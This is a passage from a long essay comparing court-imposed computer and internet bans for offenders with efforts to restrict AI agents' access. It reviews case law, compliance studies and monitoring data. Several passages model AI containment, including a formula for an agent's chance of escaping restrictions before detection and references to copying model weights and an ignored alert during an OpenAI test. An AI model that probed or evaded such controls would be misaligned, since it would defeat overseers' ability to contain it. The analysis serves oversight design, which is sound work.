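Access is spreading quickly among AI agents, though the best data cover the tools that people publish and install more than what agents do with them. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, studied the tools that public MCP servers offer to agents.

| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
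| Share of downloads that are "action" tools, which change something | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of downloads that are general-purpose tools, such as browser control | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Share of new servers built with detectable AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The growth in general-purpose tools matters most for access bans. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and risk, so an operator can decide whether to allow it. A browser can fetch a necessary file or a piece of malware, and the operator can't tell which from the tool's name. Servers that let an agent change things as well as look at them made up 94 percent of general-purpose server downloads.

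Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Developers trying out tools probably account for much of the total, and software work made up 90 percent of downloads. The figures also leave out companies' private tools. The direction of the trend is therefore better supported than any single percentage.

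The index by Staufer and colleagues covers 30 agents that were finished products at the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP, and five were built mainly to operate a browser or a device. All 30 could write to a computer, but the index included only agents that could, so it can't show how common such access is among agents in general. Only nine had documented sandboxing or a virtual machine. Some of the others may have had protection that their makers didn't describe, since the index relied on public information and developers' replies.

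Use has grown too. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users, more than six times the February figure. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that around the start of 2026, ordinary people began letting agents control their browsers, handle their files and run scripts.

The formula can also be applied to users instead of routes. If one in 100,000 of Codex's 5 million users set it up dangerously, there would be about 50 dangerous setups. The chance of there being none would be practically zero, so nobody can promise that every agent is properly restricted. But each bad setup exposes mainly the accounts and machines that one agent can reach, so 50 of them are a much smaller problem than one fault shared by all 5 million.

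### What an imperfect ban still does

A ban can make offending harder even if it can't keep the boys offline, which was the test Frissell applied. Someone who has to borrow a computer gets less time on it, can't easily keep their own software there, and depends on people who might report them. A teenager could still check email this way, but would find it much harder to spend weeks trying to break into a military network.

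The added difficulty is smaller for software, which can keep trying without tiring. It is still considerable when the harm requires sustained access. For example, a route that stays open for an hour is nearly useless for copying a large model's weights over a capped connection.

A ban can also provide grounds to act against someone who breaks it, even if it prevents nothing. The Techdirt reader who raised the Coke machine accepted that the hacker could easily get online. But the reader added that if the hacker committed another crime over the internet, prosecutors could also charge him with violating probation, which would give them more leverage.

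For a hosted AI, the operator can act before any harm occurs. An agent that tries a forbidden address has given a reason to stop it, and nobody has to prove what it intended. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the operator notices a failed attempt with probability *d* and stops the agent. However many routes there are, the agent's chance of getting out before being stopped is at most

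*p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)*.

With *p* at 1 percent and *d* at 10 percent, the agent's chance of getting out is 9.2 percent. Without detection, an agent that tried all 300 routes would get out 95.1 percent of the time. Raising *d* to 50 percent lowers the chance to 2 percent. Even fairly poor detection can cancel most of the effect of having many routes, because every extra attempt is another chance to catch the agent.

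This calculation assumes that failed attempts are visible and that somebody responds to them. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue, so *d* was zero in practice. An agent that gets through on its first attempt leaves no failed attempt to detect. If a system has been copied, an alert may show that a copy exists but not where it is or whom to ask to stop it.

The ban also has to be specific enough that a breach is worth investigating. If buying a drink from a connected vending machine counts, the supervised person will break the rule by accident and the officer will learn to ignore breaches. Similarly, when an agent's ordinary software keeps trying to check for updates at a blocked address, the log fills with refusals of harmless requests, and an attempt that matters is easy to miss.

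## How courts restrict offenders' computer and internet use

US courts usually restrict a person's computer use as a condition of letting them live outside prison. *Probation* is a sentence served in the community instead of in prison. *Supervised release* is court-ordered supervision after a federal prison term, and its state equivalent is usually called *parole*. In each case, an officer checks that the person follows the conditions, and someone who breaks them can go to prison.

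*The Air We All Breathe* (Renberg and Sbano, 2021) reports that about four million Americans live under this kind of supervision and that tens of thousands of them have limits on their use of the internet or social media. Courts began to impose these limits in the early 1990s and now use them mostly for sexual offences, though some people convicted of fraud or hacking get them too.

### The legal test

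Federal judges have wide discretion over conditions, but each condition has to pass three tests:

- it must reasonably relate to the offence and the offender's history, or to deterrence, public safety or rehabilitation;
- it must take away no more liberty than is reasonably necessary for those purposes;
- it must fit the policy statements of the Sentencing Commission, the body that writes federal sentencing guidelines.

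Most disputes about computers concern the second test. Regional appeals courts, called circuits, hear these disputes and can disagree with one another. If the defendant objected to the condition at sentencing, the appeals court asks whether the judge abused their discretion. Otherwise it looks only for *plain error*, meaning a mistake that was obvious and affected the outcome. Under the plain-error standard, a court may uphold a condition it has doubts about because any mistake wasn't obvious.

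### Early bans

In May 1998, six months before Chesney sentenced the two California boys, the Ninth Circuit upheld a much wider ban on the hacker Kevin Mitnick. Smith (2004), in *Trends & issues in crime and criminal justice (Part II)*, reports that Mitnick could not use computers or computer and telecommunications networks, or advise anyone on computer-related work. The ban also covered future technology that could act as a computer. Mitnick argued that it was vague and too restrictive, and that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court found it reasonable because he had a record of reoffending and the public needed protection.

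Eleven years later, the Third Circuit upheld a ten-year restriction on Paul Thielemann, who had pleaded guilty to receiving child sexual abuse images and admitted encouraging abuse during online video conversations. After a 20-year prison sentence, he would need a probation officer's written approval to own or use a personal computer with internet access anywhere, including at work. The judges reasoned that he had committed his crimes through the internet, so keeping him off it would deter him and protect children. They added that he could still use a computer offline and could ask for permission to go online.

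*Third Circuit Approves Decade-Long Internet Ban for Sex Offender*, a 2010 comment in the Harvard Law Review, objected that the Third Circuit never considered whether filtering or monitoring software would work as well as the ban. The court also gave the probation officer no guidance on when to allow internet use. Because the offender, Thielemann, hadn't objected at sentencing, he had to show plain error, which makes the ruling weaker support for long bans than it looks. Two years before the ruling, the same court had struck down a lifetime ban that allowed no exceptions.

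### Packingham and the retreat from bans

In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social media sites open to minors. The justices accepted that the state had good reason to protect children but found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. The law covered people who had finished their sentences. People under supervision have fewer rights, so lower courts disagree about how much the decision helps them. The Eleventh Circuit, for example, has held that *Packingham* does not rule out an internet ban as a condition of release when the original crime involved the internet.

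The Second Circuit relied on *Packingham* in Eaglin's case in January 2019. Justia's *United States v. Eaglin* (2019) describes the restriction as a ban on going online without the court's specific permission. The ban would have lasted 11 years, according to *Internet and adult-pornography bans violate the First Amendment in child sex-offender case* (2019). Eaglin had sexual offences from 2003 and 2004 on his record, but he was under supervision for failing to register as a sex offender. The judges saw no reason to believe that any of these crimes had involved the internet.

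Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Reverses Internet Ban Condition of Supervised Release As Substantively Unreasonable* explains that the internet ban also made it harder for Eaglin to meet another condition of his release, which required him to keep a job. The court observed that "to search for a job in 2019, the Internet is nearly essential," and said it would accept a total ban only in highly unusual circumstances. The Second Circuit (2023) applied the same rule when it rejected a total ban on another man, Gonyea.

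Michael Blair's case was harder for the defence because he had used a computer to commit his crime. Police had found more than 700,000 child sexual abuse images on his hard drive. A condition of his sentence limited him, for seven years after prison, to computers and internet devices that he asked to use and his probation officer authorised. In *United States v. Blair* (2019), the Tenth Circuit rejected this condition because it let the officer refuse every request, which would amount to a total ban.

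The government asked the judges to presume the officer would be reasonable, and said Blair could return to court if the officer was not. The majority replied that he might first have to risk prison by testing the condition's limits. It cited the case of a man who had served two extra nine-month terms for acts such as answering emails and updating social media profiles without approval. Judge Baldock dissented because he thought a rule allowing someone to ask for permission was not a ban, and that the court should have read any unclear wording narrowly instead of assuming the worst.

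In October 2020, the Fifth Circuit rejected a ten-year ban on computers and the internet for Carlos Becerra, who had pleaded guilty to offences involving child sexual abuse images. It later replaced that opinion with *United States v. Becerra* (2021), which reached the same result but has little force as precedent. The court had previously upheld absolute bans of three and five years. It held that a ban must be narrow in either scope or duration, and Becerra's was neither. He would also spend about twelve and a half years in prison before the ban began, and the judges expected computers to be even more essential by then. Becerra hadn't objected at sentencing, so the court must have considered the error obvious. It told the sentencing judge to consider allowing access with approval, but not to require Becerra to get written approval for every use.

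In 2024 the Fifth Circuit rejected a lifetime internet ban that had no exceptions (Justia, *U.S. v. Nelson*, 2024). In October 2025 the Tenth Circuit reviewed a condition requiring Jason Bycroft to get written approval, for the rest of his life, to have a computer with internet access. The sentencing judge hadn't properly explained the condition (The Federal Docket, *United States v. Bycroft*, 2025). The appeals court didn't rule out such a condition, but sent the case back for "rigorous analysis" (Tenth Circuit, *United States v. Bycroft*, 2025).

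### Monitoring instead of a ban

Courts could also allow supervised computer use. Smith describes a 2001 sentence for a man who had flooded computer systems with traffic. The judge let him use a computer, provided that probation staff could monitor what he did.

Courts can impose computer monitoring after a lighter condition fails, as in the Third Circuit case *United States v. Joshua Hall* (2025). Hall had kept money he raised online by claiming it would support Donald Trump's re-election, and had threatened to kill a congressman. While on supervised release, he had to tell his probation officer about all his online accounts, but he used an undisclosed account on X to announce that he was running for Congress and to threaten the same congressman again. The judge sent him back to prison for ten months, to be followed by two years of supervision with monitoring software and unannounced searches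 of his computers.

Hall argued that this would discourage him from expressing political views and invade his privacy. The appeals court upheld the condition because he had used a computer in most of his offences and had misled his officer about the account. The searches were limited mainly to checking that the software worked and that nobody had tampered with it. *Packingham* didn't help him because he could still go online, post and run for office. The decision isn't binding precedent, and Hall too had to show plain error. But in 2018 the same court had rejected a requirement that another man get approval before using a computer or the internet, so it distinguished monitoring from a ban.

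Under the first condition, the officer relied on Hall to report his own accounts. Monitoring software makes detection depend less on the supervised person's honesty, at least on the devices that run it.

### Too harsh, or impossible to enforce

Judges often mention how widespread the internet has become, nearly always to explain why a ban is too harsh. In Blair's case, the judges quoted an earlier description of the internet as "a necessary component of modern life". Frissell instead objected that a ban wouldn't work.

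Writing for the Australian Institute of Criminology in 2004, Smith argued that these restrictions are hard to enforce. Seizing an offender's computer doesn't stop them from using one in a library or an internet café. Few probation officers had the training to examine a computer thoroughly, so a skilled offender could probably hide what they were doing. Smith acknowledged that these points rested on logic, because there were too few cases to study statistically.

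Both arguments came up in *White*, a 2001 case that the Tenth Circuit cited when it decided Blair's. A judge had barred White from possessing a computer with internet access. The appeals court found the ban too narrow, because he could still use a computer in a library or café, and too broad, because it stopped him from doing harmless things online such as checking the weather.

Making a ban easier to enforce tends to make it harsher, and the reverse is also true. Closing off libraries and cafés restricts the offender further, while allowing exceptions gives the officer more to watch. A ban is harshest on someone who obeys it, so a court that rejects one as too harsh has usually assumed that it would work. Most of these rulings are therefore weak evidence that access restrictions can't be enforced. They also shouldn't be used as evidence about AI systems, because no court has to weigh an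 AI agent's liberty.

The US statute has no separate requirement that a condition be enforceable. The closest rule comes from the Third Circuit, which holds that a condition restricting a constitutional freedom is invalid if it brings no benefit to public safety. An unenforceable ban could be challenged on that ground, but the decisions in Eaglin, Blair and Becerra did not rest on it.

### Current federal practice

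U.S. Courts' *Cybercrime-Related Conditions* provides the federal judiciary's standard wording for judges and probation officers. It defines a *computer device* as anything that computes or connects to the internet or another network, including laptops, phones, tablets, game systems and smart appliances. In a 2003 case that Smith describes, a defendant complained that a similar condition was vague because it might cover even a television or a watch. The Ninth Circuit saw no reasonable possibility that anyone would read it that way, but the official wording now names smart watches and smart televisions.

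The definition mainly determines what a person has to disclose. Under the general condition, they must tell the officer about every computer device they own or can use, and about their internet and social media accounts. They need approval before getting or using another device. The condition doesn't require monitoring, which the judge has to add separately.

An officer's ability to monitor a device depends on its software. *Standard* devices run Windows, Mac OS, Android or iOS, and commonly available monitoring programs work on them, though better on some than on others. According to the guidance, no practical monitoring exists for *non-standard* devices, which include computers running Linux, game consoles, voice assistants and most smart appliances. The officer assesses each of these for risk and may approve it, change its settings or prohibit it. Commercial software companies therefore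 help determine which devices a person under supervision may use, because they choose which systems to support.

Approval, monitoring and searches are meant to cover one another's gaps.

| Measure | What it does | Its main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and approval | Gives the officer a list of permitted devices | Relies on the person to be honest |
| Settings and monitoring software | Restricts and reports use of approved standard devices | Covers only devices the officer knows about |
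| Unannounced computer searches | Check that the software works and the settings haven't changed | Happen only from time to time |
| Searches on reasonable suspicion | Can cover a home, a vehicle, papers and stored data | Need a specific reason to suspect a breach |

The first two measures can fail together. If someone doesn't disclose a phone, it won't be on the officer's list or have monitoring software, so the officer will probably learn of it only through a search or a tip. Two of OpenAI's layers failed together in a similar way in July.

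Judges can also regulate what a person does online. They can use a blocklist of forbidden sites and activities, or an allowlist of permitted ones for someone who poses a higher risk or has broken lighter rules. A person may be limited to two standard devices, because managing more takes up staff time, and may have to pay for the monitoring. In one case before the Second Circuit, the sentencing judge had initially limited a man named Darrah to a single monitored device, and probation staff could adjust that limit if there were no problems. The Second Circuit has reasoned that if a court can order someone to join a monitoring programme, it can make internet access depend on joining.

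The strictest option, "No Computer Use", is for rare cases where the risk of harm is great or the person has repeatedly broken lighter conditions. It bars only personal use, so the person can still use public machines such as cash dispensers, kiosks and payment terminals, and can use an employer's computer with approval. The connected Coke machine that a Techdirt reader asked about probably counts as a computer device, but buying a drink from it probably isn't a breach.

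### England and Wales

A court in England and Wales can restrict internet use through a *sexual harm prevention order* (SHPO), usually when it convicts someone of a listed offence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Sexual Harm Prevention Orders (SHPOs)* explains that the order lasts at least five years and can contain only prohibitions necessary to protect the public from sexual harm. Breaching an SHPO is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, whereas in the United States a breach of supervised release can lead a judge to revoke the release.

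English judges moved away from total bans at about the same time as American ones. In *R v Smith* (2011), which concerned an earlier type of order, the Court of Appeal noted that complete bans on computers or the internet had once been common, but courts had since begun to quash them as unnecessary and disproportionate. In *R v Parsons* (2017), the court confirmed that a blanket internet ban is suitable only in the most exceptional cases, and required the terms of an order to be effective, clear, realistic, proportionate and tailored to the facts.

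*Parsons* also dealt with technology that comes built into ordinary devices. An order can prohibit someone from deliberately installing encryption software, for example, but it shouldn't cover encryption that the device needs to operate, because a person could then break the order just by switching on a new phone.

English guidance asks directly about enforcement. The prosecution service lists three questions from the Sentencing Council: whether an order would minimise the risk, whether it is proportionate, and "Can it be policed effectively?" Its suggested internet term lets a person use a connected device on these conditions:

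- they tell the police within three days of getting it;
- it keeps a record of internet use, which they don't delete;
- they let the police inspect it and install monitoring software.

Computers in workplaces, libraries, job centres and colleges are exempt, although the person must tell the police about one they use at work. The order therefore permits the use of library computers, which according to Smith would defeat a ban. The exemption gives the police less to enforce and lets the person look for work without breaking the order, but what they do on those computers goes unmonitored.

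Since 29 November 2022, courts have had a stronger duty to consider enforcement when an SHPO requires someone to do something, such as attend a treatment programme or take a lie-detector test. Under section 347A of the Sentencing Act 2020, set out in *Sexual harm prevention orders* (2022), the court must name a person or organisation to supervise the requirement, after hearing evidence from them on whether it is suitable and enforceable. The supervisor must tell the police if the offender fails to comply. Separate rules apply to electronic tags.

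Section 347A, Parliament's most explicit rule on enforceability, was written for treatment and testing. A judge who bars someone from the internet doesn't have to hear evidence on enforceability under that section, but must still consider whether the order is realistic. The suggested internet term is worded as a prohibition with exceptions, so it probably falls outside the duty to hear evidence as well.

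### The case for total bans and the case against

Some lawyers think courts have gone too far in rejecting total bans. McKay (2003), in *Guardrails on the Information Superhighway*, argued that many sex offenders should stay offline while under supervision. Judges had suggested filtering software as a milder alternative, but it blocked only web pages, so an offender could still contact children through chat rooms or email. New pages also appeared too fast for any officer to keep a list of forbidden sites up to date.

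McKay thought judges exaggerated what a ban takes away. He said a person without the internet could still mail a tax return, visit a bank and watch the news on television. Some courts had compared an internet ban to barring a fraudster from using the telephone. He replied that people need telephones in emergencies, and that society has a stronger interest in preventing child abuse than in preventing theft. He thought judges should weigh each sex offender's need for access against the risk, rather than impose a ban on all of them.

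Renberg and Sbano argue that banning offenders from the internet now makes it harder for them to return to ordinary life, which supervision is supposed to help them do. In 2019, 90 percent of American adults had internet service. People use it to find work, contact doctors, follow politics and keep up friendships, and during the pandemic many treatment programmes for offenders moved online. Renberg and Sbano praise *Dalton v. State*, a 2020 decision in which an Alaska appeals court rejected a rule requiring a probation officer's approval for all internet use. But they report that most federal circuits protect offenders less than the Third and Tenth do, and accept bans or restrictions when the crime involved the internet.

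McKay's claim about offline alternatives is now weak by his own standard. He wrote that courts should consider the available alternatives until the internet offered opportunities that people couldn't get elsewhere. By 2010, the Harvard comment cited a major newspaper that had stopped printing and published only online. His criticism of filters was sounder, but monitoring has since answered part of it. The software described in Blair's conditions could record keystrokes, emails and chats as well as the websites he visited.

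His point about staffing is stronger. In Wayne County, Michigan, 249 probation officers were responsible for more than 30,000 people, or about 120 each, and examining computers takes time. Under a total ban, finding a forbidden laptop is enough to establish a breach, whereas monitored use requires someone to read the reports and judge what they mean. A ban therefore takes less staff time to enforce, but only after an officer has found a device.

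## Whether restricted people comply

There is more evidence now on whether offenders obey computer restrictions than when Smith wrote in 2004. Most of it comes from English police forces, but the samples are small and good comparison groups are rare. Restrictions on two whole groups, prisoners and Australian children, provide further evidence.

### Image offenders in Greater Manchester

Flynn, Hill and colleagues (*Examining the sexual offending patterns of registered sexual offenders in Greater Manchester*, 2024) studied a random sample of 188 people suspected of offences involving indecent images of children between 2013 and 2022. They checked local police records and the Police National Computer to see what else each person had done before and afterwards. Of the sample, 102 had to register with the police as sex offenders, and 86 of those were also under a Sexual Harm Prevention Order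 (SHPO).

Of the 86 people under an SHPO, 34 (40 percent) breached it. In slides on the same project, Flynn and colleagues count 37 people on the register who broke their conditions, about half of them more than once. Both counts include only breaches the police found, so the true numbers are probably higher.

The team published a journal article on the study in 2025, with Wainwright as lead author. Rory Kelly summarises it in *Sexual harm prevention orders*, a 2025 evidence review for the Sentencing Academy, which publishes research on sentencing in England and Wales. Common breaches included concealing devices, deleting internet history and installing cleaning software. The researchers thought this behaviour suggested further image offences. People who do these things break the terms that let the police check whether they are obeying the others, so an officer who finds a deleted history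 can prove a breach but may never learn what the person viewed.

After registration, 56 of the 102 people (55 percent) committed another sexual offence. Earlier research had found that fewer than 5 percent of image offenders reoffended over four years, but some people in the Manchester sample had about ten years to reoffend. According to Kelly, the article concluded that registration and SHPOs did not prevent reoffending and did not appear to deter it. But the study can't show how many people would have reoffended without an order, so it doesn't establish that the orders had no effect.

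Comparing people with and without orders won't settle this. The team's figures imply that about 63 percent of those under an SHPO committed a further offence of some kind, compared with about 28 percent of those not on the register. This doesn't show that the orders cause crime, because courts mostly impose them after a conviction, whereas the unregistered group includes suspects who were never charged, some of whom may have been innocent. Among registered people without an SHPO the rate was 69 percent, but there were only 16 of them. The count of further offences may also include some breaches, because breaching an SHPO is itself a crime.

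### A similar order with a better result

A magistrates' court can impose a *sexual risk order* restricting someone who has no conviction, if the police persuade it to. Whitten, Neyroud and Neyroud (2025) compared people under these orders with people for whom the police had considered but not obtained one. They gave each person a monthly harm score based on arrests, with more serious offences counting for more. Kelly reports that the average score fell by 84.5 percent among those who received an order, and by 93 percent among the most harmful offenders. The comparison group's score rose, though the rise could have been due to chance.

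This design is better than the Manchester one because the police had been worried enough about both groups to consider an order. But nobody assigned the orders at random, and the researchers accept that another difference between the groups could explain the result. For example, the people without orders were five years younger on average. Whitten (2025), in *Sexual risk orders (SROs)*, says he began the research while running a police unit that investigated serious sexual offences. He was concerned about suspects who posed a clear risk but whom he often couldn't prosecute. He therefore knew the problem well, and perhaps also hoped the orders would work.

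Arrests are an imperfect measure of harm. If an order makes someone hide their offending better, measured harm falls just as it would if they had stopped. Closer police attention could also lead to more arrests and mask a real improvement. The result covers whole orders, whatever their conditions, so it can't show what limiting internet access achieved.

Kelly concludes that there is little empirical evidence on whether sexual harm prevention orders (SHPOs) work, and a clear need for direct research. Courts in England and Wales imposed 6,113 SHPOs in 2023/24, although the law allows a court to impose one only if it will be effective. The law reform charity JUSTICE found in 2023 that there was no national system for assessing such orders and no clear standard for what "effective" meant.

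Kelly also describes a 2019 Home Office review of SHPOs that ban foreign travel. Officers from nine police forces told the reviewers that people generally obeyed these bans. The reviewers interviewed only one or two officers from each force and recorded their beliefs rather than measuring what offenders did. If the officers were right, one reason may be that most ways out of the country pass through a passport check, which has no equivalent for internet access.

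### What monitoring software finds

Surrey Police took part in a six-month pilot of monitoring software when the UK had about 32,300 registered sex offenders, less than half of today's number. The software searched offenders' computers for particular words and phrases, and officers reviewed the matches remotely. The researchers reported that it could help officers catch inappropriate use and identify positive use, which officers could then encourage. They proposed the software as an addition to ordinary supervision. Only six officers supervised the participants, so the pilot was too small to show whether the software reduced offending.

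In October 2020 Durham's police force began a programme, with more than £280,000 from the Home Office, to train specialist officers and speed up the gathering of digital evidence. *New programme targets those breaching Sexual Harm Prevention Orders* (Thompson, 2021) gives the force's figures for the year to the end of March 2021, when it found 18 registered offenders in breach of an SHPO, up 38 percent on the year before. Eight had been charged by June. The alleged offences included using unregistered devices, using online aliases and deleting search histories, much like the breaches in Manchester.

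Monitoring software also creates work. Nottinghamshire Police began installing an app in January 2021 that alerts officers to prohibited words, images and behaviour. The inspector in charge, whose team was responsible for about 1,300 people, expected "considerable extra work" from it (Jacques, 2021, *Force using new software app to monitor sex offenders' online behaviour*).

The software is now widespread, if its main supplier is right. Smoothwall's *Offender Monitoring for UK Police Forces*, an advertisement for its eSafe product, claims that eSafe monitors more than 7,500 registered sex offenders for 37 of 44 UK forces, and that the company provides 20 to 30 statements a month for use as evidence. That is three to five statements a year for every 100 people monitored. Some breaches never lead to a prosecution and others occur on devices without the software, so this figure isn't a breach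 rate.

American probation officers have used Field Search, a program that lets someone without forensic training search a computer quickly. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs said the program had "not been scientifically validated" and relied on testimonials from officers. Although testimonials can show that the program finds things, they can't show how much it misses.

### More breaches or better detection

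Durham's 38 percent increase could be good news or bad news. The number of breaches that the police find depends on how many people commit and on what share the police detect:

*detected breaches = actual breaches × share detected*.

The police know only how many offenders they catch in breach. Durham's figures imply that they caught about 13 in the first year and 18 in the second. If, for illustration, 50 offenders were really in breach in the first year, the police caught 26 percent of them. In the second year, three very different combinations of the number in breach and the share caught would all produce a count of 18.

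| What changed in the second year | People really in breach | Share detected | People found in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection improved, compliance stayed the same | 50 | 36% | 18 |
| Compliance got worse, detection stayed the same | 69 | 26% | 18 |
| Compliance improved and detection improved more | 36 | 50% | 18 |

The last row shows what a successful programme might look like, with fewer people breaking the rules and the police catching more of those who do. A newspaper reporting only the number of detected breaches would still show a 38 percent increase.

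Better detection probably explains some of Durham's rise, because the new programme was meant to improve it. Compliance may also have worsened, since a senior Durham officer said online offenders had become more active during the pandemic. The rise could also be due to chance. If nothing had changed and breaches came to light at random, two years with a total of 31 breaches would differ by five or more nearly half the time.

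A police force could tell these explanations apart by examining the devices of a random sample of offenders each year, equally thoroughly each time. A change in the share found in breach would then reflect their behaviour. But the checks would still miss devices the police don't know about. An anonymous survey might reveal some of those, if offenders trusted it enough to admit to a crime.

### Electronic tags

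Studies of electronic tags have the same problem. A tag shows where someone is, or whether they are at home when they should be. Like monitoring software, it lets an officer detect breaches that might otherwise go unnoticed, though it doesn't restrict internet use.

The National Reentry Resource Center's *Electronic Monitoring Reduces Recidivism* summarises a US National Institute of Justice study of people supervised in Florida between 2001 and 2007. The study found that electronic tagging reduced the risk of breaking the terms of supervision by 31 percent. For example, if 40 in every 100 people would have broken the terms without a tag, about 28 would have done so with one.

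Bouffard and Butler, of Iowa State University, found the opposite in 40 years of probation records from a midwestern state. People with electronic monitoring, especially those with GPS tags, were significantly more likely to fail to complete their supervision than people on ordinary probation, according to the US National Criminal Justice Association. The tags revealed many minor technical violations. Bouffard and Butler didn't look at new crimes, so their result doesn't show that tagging made anyone more dangerous.

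Both studies could be right. A tag may deter people from serious breaches, such as disappearing, while revealing small ones that an officer would never have noticed, such as getting home late. Whether the number of recorded failures goes up or down then depends partly on how officers and courts respond to small breaches. A court that sends people to prison for them will record more failures than one that gives warnings, even if people behave the same way in both places.

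Courts at first used tags mainly for lower-risk offenders and later extended them to people accused of serious violence and sexual offences, which could partly explain a higher failure rate over 40 years. Bouffard and Butler suggest that courts combine tags with support programmes, or deal with minor violations without ending someone's probation. Their advice also applies to monitored computers, where a harmless unregistered games console can count as a breach.

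### Too many offenders and slow examinations

Detection also depends on staff having time to look. Ansbro and Fitzgibbon (2025), in *The UK sex offender register*, interviewed 64 police officers, probation officers and other professionals. Participants overwhelmingly considered the register essential, but their biggest concern was that it kept growing while resources stayed the same. England and Wales had about 27,500 registered sex offenders in 2002 and 70,052 by March 2024. One officer had started with 12 offenders in 1997 and now had 90. At about 220 working days a year, that officer has less than two and a half days a year for each person, including home visits, risk assessments and device checks.

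Ansbro and Fitzgibbon also cite a 2021 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that registration had no effect on reoffending. Most of this research is American. It doesn't directly test limits on internet use, because registration mainly requires people to disclose information, but it gives some reason to doubt that disclosure alone changes behaviour much.

*The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse*, a 2026 report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that in some forces one supervisor could be responsible for 500 registered offenders. Many forces had large backlogs of home visits and risk assessments. Some had completed only 76 to 90 percent of their assessments and risk plans, against a standard of at least 95 percent. Under the guidance, visits should be unannounced, but some forces told offenders they were coming, which gives them time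 to hide a device, and had no clear policy on when to give notice.

Some teams had no equipment for a quick check of a phone or computer during a visit. A full examination by specialists takes longer, and the inspectors found that waiting times varied greatly and were "often too long". A delay can leave children without enough protection for months. OpenAI's delay in the Hugging Face case lasted 54 days even though it already had the relevant machines and logs, while police first have to find the device and then wait their turn to have it examined.

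The inspectors also found that some forces had wrongly moved offenders to "reactive management", a lower level of supervision. Most of these offenders were still under a civil order such as an SHPO, but the police had cut back on checking whether they complied. The report draws on inspections from 2021/22 and 2023–25, so some forces may have improved since.

### Mobile phones in prison

Frissell thought a computer ban could work only if the court locked the boys up. Prison is a good test of that claim because staff control the building, can search everyone in it, and don't have to judge how a phone is being used, since any unauthorised phone is forbidden.

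Phones still get into prisons in England and Wales. According to The Justice Gap's *Prisoners locked up 22 hours a day as drugs spread through jails*, the prisons inspectorate's annual report for April 2025 to March 2026 found that criminal gangs were using drones to deliver phones to order, along with drugs. In the inspectorate's surveys, 41 percent of men and 38 percent of women said it was easy to get drugs in their prison. Phones may be easier or harder to get than drugs.

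Professional Security's *'Concerning rise' in violence in prisons* reports that the inspectors blamed more than a lack of technology. They found good use of body scanners, cameras and defences against drones, but also weak gates and windows, and netting that nobody had replaced. These gaps matter because a package that arrives through a window bypasses the scanner at the entrance.

According to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice*, Mauritian Prime Minister Navin Ramgoolam told parliament that prison authorities had seized 579 phones since November 2024, 41 of them on prisoners and the other 538 elsewhere in the prisons. The prisons have body and baggage scanners, phone detectors, anti-drone systems and phone-signal jammers, and they search staff and visitors as well as prisoners. Jamming should make a smuggled phone useless, so the continued smuggling suggests that it doesn't work everywhere. The government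 plans to modernise the jammers at one prison and is installing nets to stop people throwing things in.

About 93 percent of the phones weren't on anybody when staff found them, which makes it hard to prove who used them. Officials passed 41 cases of suspected criminal use to the police. One person had been charged, five investigations had closed and 35 were still open. An opposition politician, Adrien Duval, argued that about 280 seized SIM cards could have helped identify users, because the law requires people to register SIM cards. Ramgoolam couldn't confirm the number but promised to look into it.

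Neither country's figures show what share of prisoners have access to a phone, and the number of phones doesn't settle it because prisoners can share a phone or own several. Seizure counts, like counts of detected breaches, are ambiguous, since a high number could mean that searches work well or that many phones are getting in. The evidence does show that physical confinement doesn't completely keep out forbidden items when people outside can make money by supplying them.

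### Australia's minimum age for social media

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring certain social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, so a 14-year-old with an account isn't breaking the law. The regulator, eSafety, initially identified ten platforms it thought the law covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat.

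eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) reports that companies had restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. They had blocked more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These first official figures count accounts rather than children, and one child can have accounts on several platforms. Some of the accounts may also have been unused.

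*Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better idea of what children were doing. eSafety surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around when the law took effect, and again about three months later. One parent of each child also took part.

| Measure | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
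| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents of social media users who didn't know about the use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms hardly changed. About 13 percent of all the children went from having an account to having none, and most of them kept using restricted platforms without one. Only 3 percent of the children gave up both their accounts and the platforms. The law restricts accounts, so children can still watch some services without logging in or use a parent's or friend's account.

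eSafety asked the children who still had accounts why, and they could give more than one reason. Half (50.2 percent) said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37.1 percent had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2 percent said an age check had got their age wrong. Parents had helped 10.9 percent of them get around a check, and 7.4 percent had used a VPN, a service that can hide a user's location. Most children didn't need much ingenuity, because the companies had done little to stop them.

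A study in the medical journal *The BMJ* found much the same. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* reports that researchers at the University of Newcastle, in Australia, followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. Three months after the law took effect, more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers, told the Korean broadcaster SBS that only 66 percent had been asked their age, as 정 reports in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*. Platforms most commonly checked age by asking users to enter it.

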